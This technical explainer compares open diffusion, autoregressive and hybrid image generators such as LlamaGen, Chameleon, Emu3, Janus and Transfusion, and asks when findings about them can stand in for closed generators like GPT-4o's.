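# Open autoregressive and hybrid image generators as stand-ins for closed ones

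## How diffusion, autoregressive and hybrid image generators work

A text-to-image generator is a neural network, or a small set of them, that turns a written prompt into a picture. Since 2022 researchers have studied the Stable Diffusion family of generators far more closely than any other. Its developers published the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training and uses to compute its output. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computer and look at every intermediate value. Most of what researchers know about the inside of image generators comes from studying Stable Diffusion.

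Many people now make images with systems other than Stable Diffusion, such as GPT-4o and Gemini. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes the image generators in both as proprietary systems embedded in multimodal language models. A closed native generator is a proprietary image generator that its maker describes as part of a multimodal model and that the public can reach only through a product or an API (a programming interface that takes a prompt and returns an image). Outsiders cannot inspect how it works, and its design may have little in common with Stable Diffusion's. Some open models also use other designs. Some of these generate an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, and others combine that approach with diffusion. Can a researcher draw conclusions about a closed system by studying one of these open models?

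When an open model stands in for a closed one, the conclusions depend on whether findings and methods from the first also hold for the second. Until recently, there were few findings or methods to transfer. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) did not cover unified models, which both interpret and generate images, because Lin, Basu and colleagues knew of no studies that had examined such a model's internals. Such studies now exist. How far their results transfer depends first on which components two generators share.

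### Latent diffusion

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that Stable Diffusion follows. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, often took hundreds of GPU days to train, and used much of that computation on detail too fine for anyone to notice. To reduce the computation, the paper splits the work into two stages.

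An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position, so a 512×512 colour image (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64×64×4 grid (16,384 numbers). The generator itself works only on these grids.

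Training the generator means adding noise and learning to recognise it. Take the latent z₀ of a real image, draw random noise ε from a normal distribution, and mix the two. In the notation of *DeltaDeno* (2025), a later paper that builds on the method:

zₜ = αₜ·z₀ + σₜ·ε

The step number t sets the proportions of image latent and noise in the mixture, which is almost all noise by the last step. The network receives the noisy latent zₜ, the step t and the prompt y, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise ε. Training lowers the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖², averaged over images, steps and noise samples.

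To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. It runs the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, typically for dozens of steps. The decoder then produces the pixels in a single pass. The network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid to a coarse resolution and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

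The prompt takes a separate route. A text encoder first turns it into one vector per text token. Rombach and colleagues trained theirs together with the generator. The early Stable Diffusion releases instead took the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and kept it frozen, which means that training the generator left it unchanged. At several depths in the U-Net, image positions then look up the prompt by cross-attention:

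Q = W_Q·φ(zₜ), K = W_K·τ(y), V = W_V·τ(y), output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Here φ(zₜ) is the U-Net's features at that depth, τ(y) is the text encoder's output, d is the length of the key vectors, and the W's are learned matrices. Each image position has a query, and each text token has a key and a value. The match between a position's query and a token's key determines the weight of that token's value at that position. Each position's weights sum to one over the prompt. With N positions and M text tokens, the weights form an N×M table called the attention map, and the column for a word such as "orange" is a rough heat map of where that word influenced the image.

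This arrangement is unusually convenient to study. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters only through cross-attention, and the text vectors stay the same throughout because the image positions read from them without changing them.

### Joint attention in later diffusion models

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced Stable Diffusion 3. Esser, Kulal and colleagues judged that feeding a fixed text representation into the model, for instance by cross-attention, was not ideal. They replaced the U-Net of earlier Stable Diffusion models with a transformer, cut the latent into 2×2 patches, and put the patches and text tokens in one sequence. Every position in the sequence can attend to every other, which is called joint attention. Text and image keep separate weights for everything except the attention operation itself.

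FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, has a similar design. Batifol and colleagues describe a series of "double stream" blocks, with separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 "single stream" blocks that use one set of weights for both. The model then discards the text positions and decodes the image positions. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading text-to-image models of this kind now use Stable Diffusion 3's arrangement.

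Both models also replace noise prediction with rectified flow, a form of flow matching. The noisy latent lies on a straight line between image and noise, zₜ = (1 − t)x + tε, and the network predicts its direction, ε − x. Generation still begins with noise and updates the whole latent step by step, so diffusion and flow matching can be grouped together for most purposes here.

The change in attention matters more. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides joint attention into image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image, and text-to-text. Since text positions can now attend to image positions, the vector that started out as "orange" changes from layer to layer and can pick up information about the picture. The attention weights also mean something slightly different, because an image position in Stable Diffusion 3 divides its attention among the prompt and all the image patches (4,096 at 1024×1024). The share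 that goes to words can therefore be small in one layer and large in the next.

FLUX.1 also receives one pooled vector for the whole prompt, as well as the vectors for single text tokens. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how this pooled vector sets the normalisation and gating inside the transformer blocks. Attention maps do not show this influence. A method that edits the cross-attention layers of the first Stable Diffusion therefore has no exactly equivalent layers to edit in Stable Diffusion 3, even though both are diffusion models with several developers in common.

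### Writing an image token by token

Autoregressive generators take their method from language models and are built in two stages. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes these stages for an early example. The first stage trains a visual tokenizer. Its encoder produces a vector for each cell of a grid, replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and outputs that entry's number. Its decoder turns the numbers back into pixels. The second stage freezes the tokenizer and trains a network to predict the numbers.

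LlamaGen is a plain instance. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, took the architecture of the language model Llama almost unchanged and trained it on images. At its standard setting the tokenizer turns a 256×256 picture into a 16×16 grid of entries from a codebook of 16,384. That is 256 tokens of 14 bits each, or 448 bytes for the entire picture, and whatever those 448 bytes leave out the decoder has to make up. The tokens then go into a single row in reading order, left to right and top to bottom, and the model assigns the image x a probability given the prompt c:

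p(x | c) = ∏ₖ p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, c)

By the chain rule, any distribution over sequences can be factored this way, and the order could just as well run from bottom to top. The model's quality depends on the order chosen and on how well one network can approximate all the factors. In training, the network predicts each token from the true tokens before it, but in generation it predicts from the tokens it has already produced, so a poor token at position 40 becomes part of the context for the next 216.

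LlamaGen places the output of a separate text encoder at the head of the sequence, while other discrete-token models keep words and image tokens in one shared vocabulary. In both cases the prompt is the earlier part of the sequence, and there is no cross-attention layer. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the text positions, which come first, receive no information from the image. In this one respect, these models resemble the original Stable Diffusion more than Stable Diffusion 3 does, although their text vectors do change from layer to layer.

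A hybrid model predicts text token by token and produces images by diffusion or flow matching, using either one network or closely connected networks. *Transfusion* (2024) combined both methods in a single model, and many people call this type of design Transfusion-style.

### Classifier-free guidance

Nearly all of these systems share one trick for making the picture follow the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it for diffusion. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to predict the noise both with the condition and without it. At each generation step the sampler runs both predictions and extrapolates from one past the other:

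ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε̂(zₜ, y) − w·ε̂(zₜ)

With w = 0 this is the ordinary prediction. Raising w gives images that fit the condition better and resemble each other more. Guidance is usually explained as favouring images from which a classifier could recover the condition. Ho and Salimans based their formula on that idea, but pointed out that the combined prediction is not, in general, the gradient of any actual classifier.

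Sun and colleagues carried the trick over to tokens. Before a network of this kind picks a token it gives every codebook entry a score, or logit, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Guidance acts on the logits, where ℓ_c is the score with the prompt and ℓ_u the score without it:

ℓ = ℓ_u + s·(ℓ_c − ℓ_u)

This is the same extrapolation with s = 1 + w, so a guidance scale of 3 in one paper can be a scale of 2 in another.

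Suppose a codebook has three entries, the prompt asks for a bowl of oranges, and the model has so far drawn plain background. (The numbers are invented.)

| Codebook entry | Logit without prompt | Logit with prompt | Guided logit, s = 3 | Probability, prompt only | Probability, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More background | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 69% | 12% |
| Orange peel | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 25% | 88% |
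| Grass | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6% | 0.4% |

The prompt raises the score of orange peel by 1.5. Guidance triples that increase and leaves the background's score unchanged, since the prompt did not affect it. A decoder that always picks the top-scoring entry would choose background when s is below about 1.67 and peel when it is higher.

Real models behave much like this. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran LlamaGen and two larger open models, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 and Emu3, with the prompt but without guidance, always choosing the most likely token. The resulting images were nearly a single colour. When they decoded from the difference ℓ_c − ℓ_u alone, the images had too much texture.

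To find out why, they filled the first fifth of the image positions with one repeated token and let each model continue. With a prompt, 55% of Emu3's later tokens repeated the planted one, compared with 73% of Lumina-mGPT's and 75% of LlamaGen's. With an empty prompt, the figures were 52%, 68% and 75%. The tendency to repeat therefore depends little on the prompt, and guidance works because it multiplies only what the prompt changes. Always taking the top token is an extreme setting. Ordinary sampling draws tokens at random, so the flat pictures show which tokens the models rank first, not what a user would normally get without guidance.

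Zhou and colleagues attribute the repetition to the fact that photographs are mostly smooth areas. They prove that, if texture is rare enough, training a simplified transformer with one attention layer can succeed almost perfectly and still leave this bias in place.

This is already a small case of transfer, with a mixed result. The guidance formula carried over from diffusion to tokens unchanged, but the explanations for why it works don't carry over directly, because they depend on equations for noise removal that token-by-token generation doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues reused part of the prompted run in the unprompted one, which cut attention computation by about a quarter. They report that the saving extends to diffusion models.

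### Revising and committing

A diffusion model updates every position at every step, and each update can use the whole current state of the picture. A model that writes tokens in reading order chooses each token once and cannot correct an early one in light of a later one. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this decoding irrevocable.

Halfway through generation, a diffusion model has a noisy version of the whole image, while a token model has finished the top half and not started the bottom. If the token model has in some sense already determined what goes at the bottom, that information can exist only in its hidden states (the vectors that the network holds for each position after each layer), because nothing in the image reflects it yet. A finding such as "the layout settles in the first ten of fifty steps" therefore has no direct equivalent in a token model,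 where each step adds the next part of the image instead of revising the whole.

Some models called autoregressive do not generate an image one token at a time in reading order. Next-scale models predict whole grids of tokens from coarse to fine, and each grid covers the whole image. Masked models fill in several tokens at a time in random order, though *From Prediction to Perfection* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also do not revise tokens once chosen. The paper's model, TensorAR, predicts overlapping windows of k neighbouring tokens, so a token goes through up to k drafts before it is final. TensorAR is ordinary reading-order generation at k = 1 and becomes a variant of discrete diffusion when the window covers the whole image. Discrete diffusion models, which Yuan and colleagues survey, refine an entire grid of codebook entries over many steps.

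A generator can build an image from discrete tokens and still revise it many times. When a company describes its generator as autoregressive, that word alone does not establish how much of its earlier output the system can change.

### What a researcher can do with the weights

Probes are one of three common tools for studying the internals of these models. A probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained to predict a property, such as an object's colour, from the model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, though the model may not use it. Lin and colleagues point out that probing also requires labelled data and a separate classifier for each property.

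Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on "a red cube" and on "a blue cube", copies the hidden states at chosen layers and positions from one run into the other, and checks whether the cube changes colour. Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions, usually by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Errors in the resulting picture indicate what information had passed between those positions.

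All of these require access to the intermediate steps of a computation, so they need the weights. With the weights, a researcher can also compute gradients, alter the parameters, or hold the random noise fixed while changing only one thing. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses this access to trace circuits through FLUX.1, and *SHIFT* steers the same model by altering its hidden states. The guidance experiments above needed the logits with and without the prompt separately, and control over how the model picks a token.

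An API offers much less access. The caller sends a prompt, perhaps with a reference image and a few settings such as size, and gets back a finished picture. The caller can answer some questions by varying the prompt in thousands of ways and analyzing the results statistically, but cannot repeat a run with one internal value changed. The provider may also rewrite the prompt, filter the picture, or replace the model without notice, so a difference between two outputs may not come from the generator.

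### What a stand-in argument has to assume

Getting from an open model to a closed one takes four premises.

1. The closed system has the same design as the open one, at least in the parts that the finding depends on.
2. The finding holds across open models of that design, and not only in the one where somebody first noticed it.
3. Greater scale and further training do not undo it.
4. The finding has some consequence that an outsider can check in the closed system's outputs.

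A claim that GPT-4o's image generator also has the pull towards repetition would have strong support from agreement across open models, but much weaker support from similarity of design. Zhou and colleagues found the effect in all three open models they tested, which came from different developers and ranged from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. But the claim also requires GPT-4o to generate codebook tokens in something like reading order, which not all autoregressive models do.

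There is little evidence on whether larger models repeat less. Emu3, the largest of the three, repeated least, but its tokenizer and training data also differ from the others', and three models are too few to show a trend. The proof helps somewhat because it attributes the repetition to the images rather than to too little training, but it covers only one attention layer and idealised images. Further training that rewards good finished images could still change which token ranks first.

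If a closed system generates codebook tokens in reading order, it probably tends to repeat them, but this is hard to check from outside. The flat pictures that reveal this bias appear when guidance is off and the decoder always picks the most likely token, and a public image API does not normally expose either control. An outside test would need another effect of the same bias, one that persists under guidance and random sampling and that diffusion models do not also show. Until someone finds such an effect, the claim remains conditional on the closed system generating images this way.

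## Open models that generate images as discrete tokens

Several open models could stand in for a closed generator that produces images as codebook tokens, but they differ substantially. Some only generate images, while others can also answer questions about them. Some were trained on text and images together from the start, while others were built from an already trained language model. They also divide images into tokens of different sizes. A finding from one model may depend on any of these differences.

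### From pixels to codebook entries

The visual tokenizer determines what a token can stand for. In the one that Sun and colleagues built for LlamaGen, the codebook is a list of K learned vectors z₁, …, z_K. Vector quantisation replaces the encoder's vector f for each cell with the nearest of these:

q = argminₖ ‖f − zₖ‖²

The decoder looks up z_q for every cell and runs a convolutional network over the whole grid, so a token's appearance also depends on its neighbours.

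Choosing the nearest entry is a hard switch with no useful gradient, which means that an error in the pixels cannot reach the encoder in the usual way. Sun and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. The decoder receives z, but when the gradient comes back, training skips the quantisation step and passes the gradient directly to f. That only works if f and z are close, so there is an extra loss:

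‖sg[f] − z‖² + β‖f − sg[z]‖²

Here sg means "treat this as a constant". The left-hand term pulls the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the right-hand term pulls the encoder's output towards the entry, with β = 0.25.

The other losses, which compare the reconstruction with the original, are the squared pixel error, a perceptual distance, and a penalty from a second network that learns to tell reconstructions from real pictures. Training uses no captions or category labels, so the codebook is learned for reconstruction, and nothing rewards an entry for representing "cat".

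A codebook's nominal size can be misleading because the encoder may use few of its entries. When Sun and colleagues gave each of 16,384 entries a vector of 256 numbers, the encoder used about 48 of them (0.29%). With vectors of eight numbers, it used 97% and the reconstructions were much better, but with vectors of four numbers the reconstructions were bad again.

Tokenizers can encode the same 512×512 image in very different numbers of tokens and bytes. LlamaGen's standard tokenizer shrinks each side by a factor of 16, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. Each token is one of 16,384 codebook entries and takes 14 bits, so the image takes 1,792 bytes. The tokenizer in *Emu3* (2024) shrinks each side by a factor of 8, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Its codebook has 32,768 entries, so each token takes 15 bits and the image takes 7,680 bytes.

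| Model | Picture size | Factor per side | Grid | Tokens | Codebook entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGen | 512×512 | 16 | 32×32 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Emu3 | 512×512 | 8 | 64×64 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Chameleon | 512×512 | 16 | 32×32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Janus | 384×384 | 16 | 24×24 | 576 | 16,384 |

Emu3's token grid is the same size as Stable Diffusion's latent for this picture, so an attention map from Emu3 can have the same resolution as that latent. A map from LlamaGen or Chameleon has a quarter as many cells.

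A finer grid of tokens reconstructs images better but gives the generator more to predict. Sun and colleagues compared grid sizes using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images where lower is better. Their 343-million-parameter model did better with 256 tokens per image (4.21) than with 576 (5.01), while their 3.1-billion-parameter model did better with 576 (2.61) than with 256 (3.06).

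They also argue that discrete tokens no longer limit reconstruction quality. At a downsampling factor of 8, their tokenizer had a better (lower) FID than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on reconstructed ImageNet images, 0.59 against 0.74. But the autoencoder stayed closer to the original pixels, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.7 decibels against 24.5, and results on COCO showed the same split. A token decoder can therefore produce a convincing image that differs more from the original than the autoencoder's would. Anyone searching a token model's output for copies of training images should expect some differences from the originals, even when the model has reproduced the tokens exactly.

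### LlamaGen, which only draws

LlamaGen uses the architecture of a language model but does not start from one already trained on text. Sun and colleagues trained versions with 111 million to 3.1 billion parameters to generate images of a given ImageNet category, and one with 775 million parameters to generate images from text prompts. They released all the models and the code.

The text version encodes prompts with FLAN-T5 XL, a pretrained language model that stays frozen, as CLIP does in Stable Diffusion. A small network maps the encoder's output of up to 120 vectors into the generator's input space. Training started with 50 million captioned images at 256×256, then continued at 512×512 with 10 million captioned images from an internal collection, which were more attractive than the first set.

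This makes LlamaGen useful for studying token-by-token generation in isolation, but poorly suited to studying how a language model's knowledge gets into a picture, because the generator was never trained to predict words. Sun and colleagues say that a multimodal foundation model would use one vocabulary for language and images, and they leave that to later work.

### One vocabulary for text and images

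Meta's Chameleon has a single vocabulary of 65,536 text and image tokens, according to *Chameleon*, Hugging Face's documentation for the version in its software library. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that the model's design largely follows Llama 2 and that Meta trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Chameleon has no separate text encoder, and each image token can attend to the prompt in every layer.

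The public version of Chameleon cannot output images. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (June 2024) announced "key components" of the family under a research-only licence. These were models with 7 and 34 billion parameters (Meta's download page calls the larger one 30B) that accept text and images but return only text. Meta said that risks remained and that it was not releasing the image generation model at that time. Hugging Face's documentation also lists the image generation module as unreleased.

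A month later, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) got round this in *ANOLE*. They froze nearly all of the released 7-billion-parameter model and retrained only the part of the output layer that scores image tokens. That part has about 34 million weights (8,192 image entries times hidden states of 4,096 numbers), which fits their figure of fewer than 40 million. Training used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. The resulting model, Anole, generates images and can alternate between text and images within one answer. They released the weights, training code and instruction-tuning data.

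Anole's output layer was fitted to 5,859 art images, or about six million image tokens. That is too little data to teach a network to draw, so the frozen layers almost certainly held most of the ability already. This is useful for studies of the internals, because Chameleon's own weights compute Anole's hidden states before the output layer. The choice of token, however, depends on the fitted output layer. Chern and colleagues showed example pictures but reported no benchmark scores, and they did no safety training on the image side.

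Anole is also useful because it can alternate between text and images in a single response. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) built on Anole for this reason, to let a model draw intermediate pictures while it works on a problem. The paper notes that many open models described as unified can return text or an image but not a mixture, while GPT-4o and Gemini have shown the potential of mixing them. For studying this behaviour, Anole resembles the closed systems more than some open models with better image quality do.

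Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also uses one transformer for everything, with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on text, images and video. A training sequence for image generation holds the caption, then the resolution as plain text, then the image tokens with a marker at the end of each row. In part of the data, the caption comes after the image, which teaches the model to describe pictures. The loss is ordinary next-token prediction, with image tokens weighted half as much as text tokens so that they do not dominate.

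After this shared training, the developers turned Emu3 into two separate models. For Emu3-Gen, they continued training on high-quality pictures, computed the loss only on image tokens, and raised the resolution from 512 to 720 pixels. At factor 8, a 720×720 picture takes 8,100 tokens. For Emu3-Chat, they trained on image descriptions and then on questions and answers, with no loss on image tokens. Emu3-Gen is therefore a unified model that was later specialized for generation, which makes it awkward for studying how understanding and drawing interact in one model. But both checkpoints come from the same base, and comparing them with it would show which findings survive further training.

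*Emu3* offers some evidence that even a modest round of preference training can shift the statistics of a model's output without changing its design. The developers generated eight to ten pictures for each prompt, had three people rate them, and trained the model to favour the best picture over the worst. In human evaluation, the pictures improved in both looks and fit to the prompt, but automatic scores got worse. The score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear, fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and FID on COCO prompts worsened from 12.8 to 19.3. An outsider who compares a closed generator's pictures with those of an open base model has to allow for the effects of such training.

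### Separate encoders for reading and drawing

Chameleon and Emu3 use the same codebook to read images and to generate them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Janus* that this is a bad compromise, because answering a question about an image requires information about what it shows, while generating one requires fine detail about texture and position. A reconstruction codebook captures that detail well but is mediocre at representing what the image shows.

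Janus, from the company DeepSeek, has one transformer with separate input paths for understanding and generating images. For understanding, the semantic encoder SigLIP turns an image into features, and a small adaptor maps these into the transformer's input space. For generation, Janus uses LlamaGen's tokenizer, with a separate adaptor and a separate output layer for image tokens. The transformer starts as a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model. The prompt goes through that model's ordinary text input, and image tokens attend to it under a causal mask.

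Training has three stages:

- For 10,000 steps, only the adaptors and the image output layer learn, on ImageNet pictures with their category names and on captioned photographs. The language model stays frozen.
- For 180,000 steps, the language model learns too. Half of the data is for drawing, and the rest is plain text and image understanding.
- For 24,000 steps, everything except the image tokenizer learns from instructions and dialogue.

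The run took seven days on 128 GPUs. Unlike Emu3, Janus keeps both abilities in one released checkpoint.

Wu and colleagues report that Janus scored 30.5 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, while Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.4. The gap fits their argument, but it could also come from Janus starting with a trained language model and using different data. Emu3-Chat, which processes input images through its codebook, scored 31.6 on the same test with about six times as many parameters as Janus.

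Janus represents a picture it has just drawn as codebook entries, but represents a picture supplied by a user as SigLIP features. For Janus to process its own drawing as SigLIP features, someone would have to decode the drawing to pixels and feed it back in. An experiment on whether a unified model "understands" the image it is producing can therefore give different results in Janus and Chameleon because of how the two models represent images.

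Janus and LlamaGen decode images from the same kind of codebook, so a trace that appears in the pixels of both may come from their shared tokenizer rather than from next-token prediction. Finding the same trace in Emu3, whose developers adapted a different tokenizer, would be better evidence that next-token prediction causes it.

Janus-Pro, the successor, keeps the pretrained language model and the two routes, as Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, describe it.

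### How strong the stand-ins are

Some of these models are weak generators. On GenEval, *Emu3* lists LlamaGen at 0.32 and Chameleon at 0.39, both below Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.43. Janus reaches 0.61. Emu3 scores 0.66, close to the 0.67 of DALL-E 3, an older closed generator from OpenAI, but both scores rely on rewritten prompts. GPT-4V, a closed model, rewrote the prompts for Emu3 and also wrote about a million of the captions that Emu3's developers used to build their captioning model.

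A failure in LlamaGen, such as miscounted objects or garbled lettering, may come from its limited size and training data rather than from generating tokens in order. Sun and colleagues expect these failures to become less common with a larger model and more data. A finding that holds or strengthens from LlamaGen to Emu3 is safer to extend to closed models than one that appears only in LlamaGen, the weakest model.

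These models are also only partly open. LlamaGen, Emu3 and Janus were all trained partly on in-house image collections, so researchers who can inspect every weight still cannot check an output against all the training data.

### Liquid, Emu3.5 and next-scale models

Newer models fill in some of the missing combinations. Liquid adds visual tokens to the vocabulary of an existing language model and, as Shakibania and colleagues put it, keeps a strictly unified backbone. Like Janus, it starts from a trained language model, and like Chameleon, it has no separate encoder for reading images. The pretrained language model may therefore explain a result that appears in Janus and Liquid but not in Chameleon, while Janus's semantic encoder may explain why a result appears in Liquid and Chameleon but not in Janus. Nobody built the three models for this comparison, and they differ in other ways, so it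 can only suggest possible causes.

Emu3.5 is the successor to Emu3. Zhou and colleagues cite it for scaling up the same approach and offering a more flexible way to run the model. Their own experiments used Emu3, so their results on repetition still need to be checked on Emu3.5.

Next-scale models predict whole grids of tokens, from coarse to fine, rather than one token at a time. VAR introduced this approach, and Infinity uses it to generate images from text. Infinity encodes the prompt separately and feeds it in through cross-attention. It does not interpret images or write text, so it is not a unified model.

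Infinity is in some ways closer to Stable Diffusion than to Janus, although people call both Infinity and Janus autoregressive. Methods that read or edit cross-attention apply to Infinity but not to Janus, which has no cross-attention. Each of Infinity's early steps covers the whole picture coarsely, so researchers can also directly test a claim such as "the layout settles early".

That makes Infinity a good test of whether a Stable Diffusion result depends on generating images by removing noise. If the result reappears in Infinity, it can also hold in a model that predicts tokens, at least one that keeps cross-attention. It may still not hold in a closed system where prompt and picture share one sequence inside a language model. Methods can also fail to transfer between these designs. Shakibania and colleagues point out that an existing technique for removing concepts from next-scale models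 does not apply to most current unified token models.

### What guidance does to tokens

Classifier-free guidance is the component that looks most similar in token-based and diffusion models, and it behaves similarly in some respects. When Sun and colleagues raised the guidance scale of their largest ImageNet model from 1.65 to 2.00, precision (roughly, how many outputs look like real pictures) rose from 0.81 to 0.84, while recall (how much of the variety of real pictures the outputs cover) fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Raising the guidance scale in diffusion models also increases fidelity and reduces variety.

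The reasons may be different. Zhou and colleagues, whose planted-token experiments showed the pull towards repetition, also directly compared the scores with and without the prompt. They fed each model a properly guided picture and, at every position, took the codebook entries that scored highest with the prompt and those that scored highest without it. The gap between the two sets of scores was small relative to the scores themselves, so the prompt only slightly affects which tokens rank highest at any one position.

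In the planted-token runs, the models tended to keep generating whichever common token the experimenters had planted. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the flat pictures, that a few tokens always score highly.

Their proof shows how such a bias can persist despite good training. In its simplified setting, a picture consists of one background token repeated everywhere except for a short run of object tokens in a fixed place. The run's length grows only with the logarithm of the picture's length. The prompt is a single word naming the object. A one-layer transformer learns from many such pictures.

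Almost every token in this world comes before a background token, so the transformer learns that background should usually come next, both after background and after the prompt word. Once an object token has appeared, it predicts more of them. But it still ranks background first at the point where the object should begin. Such points are a tiny share of all positions, so the average loss is close to zero, yet a decoder that always takes the top token never starts the object and fills the whole picture with background. At every position of a correct picture, the top-ranked token is the same with and without the prompt. Subtracting the unprompted scores cancels the shared bias, and with a suitable guidance strength the decoder recovers the correct picture exactly.

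Zhou and colleagues used a wavelet filter to check the assumption about sparse texture on ImageNet, and it marked only a small part of the average picture as textured. This result makes the mechanism credible but does not establish that it is the main reason guidance helps under ordinary random sampling.

Later steps in a diffusion model can correct an overshoot from guidance, but a reading-order model keeps each token drawn under guidance and uses it as context for both the prompted and the unprompted prediction. Diffusion researchers have studied how the effect of guidance varies between early and late steps, and have built schedules that adjust its strength. A schedule with strong guidance early and weak guidance late, if applied unchanged to LlamaGen, would guide the top of the picture more strongly than the bottom.

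### Counterparts to the parts of Stable Diffusion

A method developed on Stable Diffusion usually depends on one or two of its parts, so it can be tried on a token model only if that model has counterparts to them. Researchers can block the path from a word to the image in all of these models, but they can edit cross-attention weights only in Infinity. Anything defined by noise level must be redefined for all of them.

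The table compares the early versions of Stable Diffusion with three groups of token models. "None" means the model has no such part, and it is followed by the nearest substitute.

| Part of Stable Diffusion | LlamaGen | Chameleon, Anole, Emu3, Janus, Liquid | Infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen text encoder | Frozen FLAN-T5 XL, whose output opens the sequence | **None.** The transformer that writes the image tokens also processes the prompt | Separate text encoder |
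| Cross-attention to the prompt | **None.** Image positions attend to the prompt within one sequence | **None.** Image positions attend to the prompt within one sequence | Cross-attention |
| Timestep (noise level) | **None.** Position in reading order tracks progress but also marks a place in the picture | **None.** Position in reading order, as in LlamaGen | **None.** The current scale tracks progress, and each scale covers the whole picture |
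| Latent that every step revises | **None.** A grid of codebook entries, each final once drawn | **None.** A grid of codebook entries, each final once drawn | **None.** A series of token grids, from coarse to fine |
| Starting noise | **None.** Randomness enters with each token drawn | **None.** Randomness enters with each token drawn | **None.** Randomness enters as the model draws each grid |
| Decoder from latent to pixels | Decoder of the visual tokenizer | Decoder of the visual tokenizer | Decoder of the visual tokenizer |

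## Open models that combine next-token prediction with diffusion

A closed generator built into a language model may be a hybrid, which generates text one token at a time and makes images by removing noise, rather than by writing codebook tokens. If so, more of what researchers learned from Stable Diffusion might apply to it, because a hybrid keeps the denoising loop and usually the continuous latent. The route from prompt to image is different, and it varies widely among hybrids, from a single network that handles both text and images to a language model with a separate diffusion model attached.

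### Transfusion

*Transfusion* uses the simplest arrangement, training a single transformer on both tasks at once. Each training example is one sequence, in which words appear as ordinary text tokens. An autoencoder turns a 256×256 picture into a 32×32 grid with eight numbers per cell, and a linear layer packs each 2×2 block of cells into one vector. The picture therefore takes up 256 positions in the sequence, between tokens that mark its beginning and end. Unlike Chameleon, the model never rounds these vectors to codebook entries.

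Training adds two losses together:

L = L_text + λ·L_image

L_text is the usual cross-entropy, −log p(yᵢ | everything before yᵢ), which is low when the model gives the correct next word a high probability. L_image is Stable Diffusion's squared error on the predicted noise, and the prompt is whatever precedes the image in the sequence. The developers set λ to 5 after preliminary experiments and did not tune it further. Both losses update the same transformer, and only small input and output layers are specific to text or images.

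Next-token prediction and diffusion need different attention patterns. A text position must not attend to later words, because they include the one it is learning to predict. Image patches have no natural order, and the model estimates the noise in all of them at once. Transfusion therefore applies a causal mask to the whole sequence but lets patches of the same image attend to each other in both directions. If the caption "a red cube" comes before a picture, "cube" can attend to "a", "red" and itself, while each patch can attend to all three words and all 256 patches. The words can't attend to the picture because it comes after them.

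In a model with 0.76 billion parameters and linear layers around the transformer, allowing two-way attention within the image cut FID from 61.3 to 20.3. When U-Net blocks replaced the linear layers, the attention mask made almost no difference (16.8 against 16.7), since those blocks already carry information in both directions.

At generation time, the model writes text until it produces the token that begins an image. The program then appends 256 vectors of pure noise and runs the denoising loop, which takes 250 steps in the paper's experiments. Each step overwrites the previous version of the image. After the last step, the program adds the token that ends the image, and the model resumes writing text.

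### The comparison with discrete tokens

The developers also trained their own Chameleon-style models, at five sizes from 0.16 to 7 billion parameters, to find out what the codebook costs. Each pair of models had the same size and amount of training. The two autoencoders had the same architecture, data and compute, apart from the codebook in one of them. At 7 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens, the 2024 results were:

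| Test | Transfusion | Chameleon-style model | Compute Transfusion needed for an equal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image realism (FID, lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 2.9% |
| Fit of image to prompt (CLIP score) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 31.9% |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 21.8% |
| Web text (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 48.9% |
| Language benchmarks (accuracy) | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

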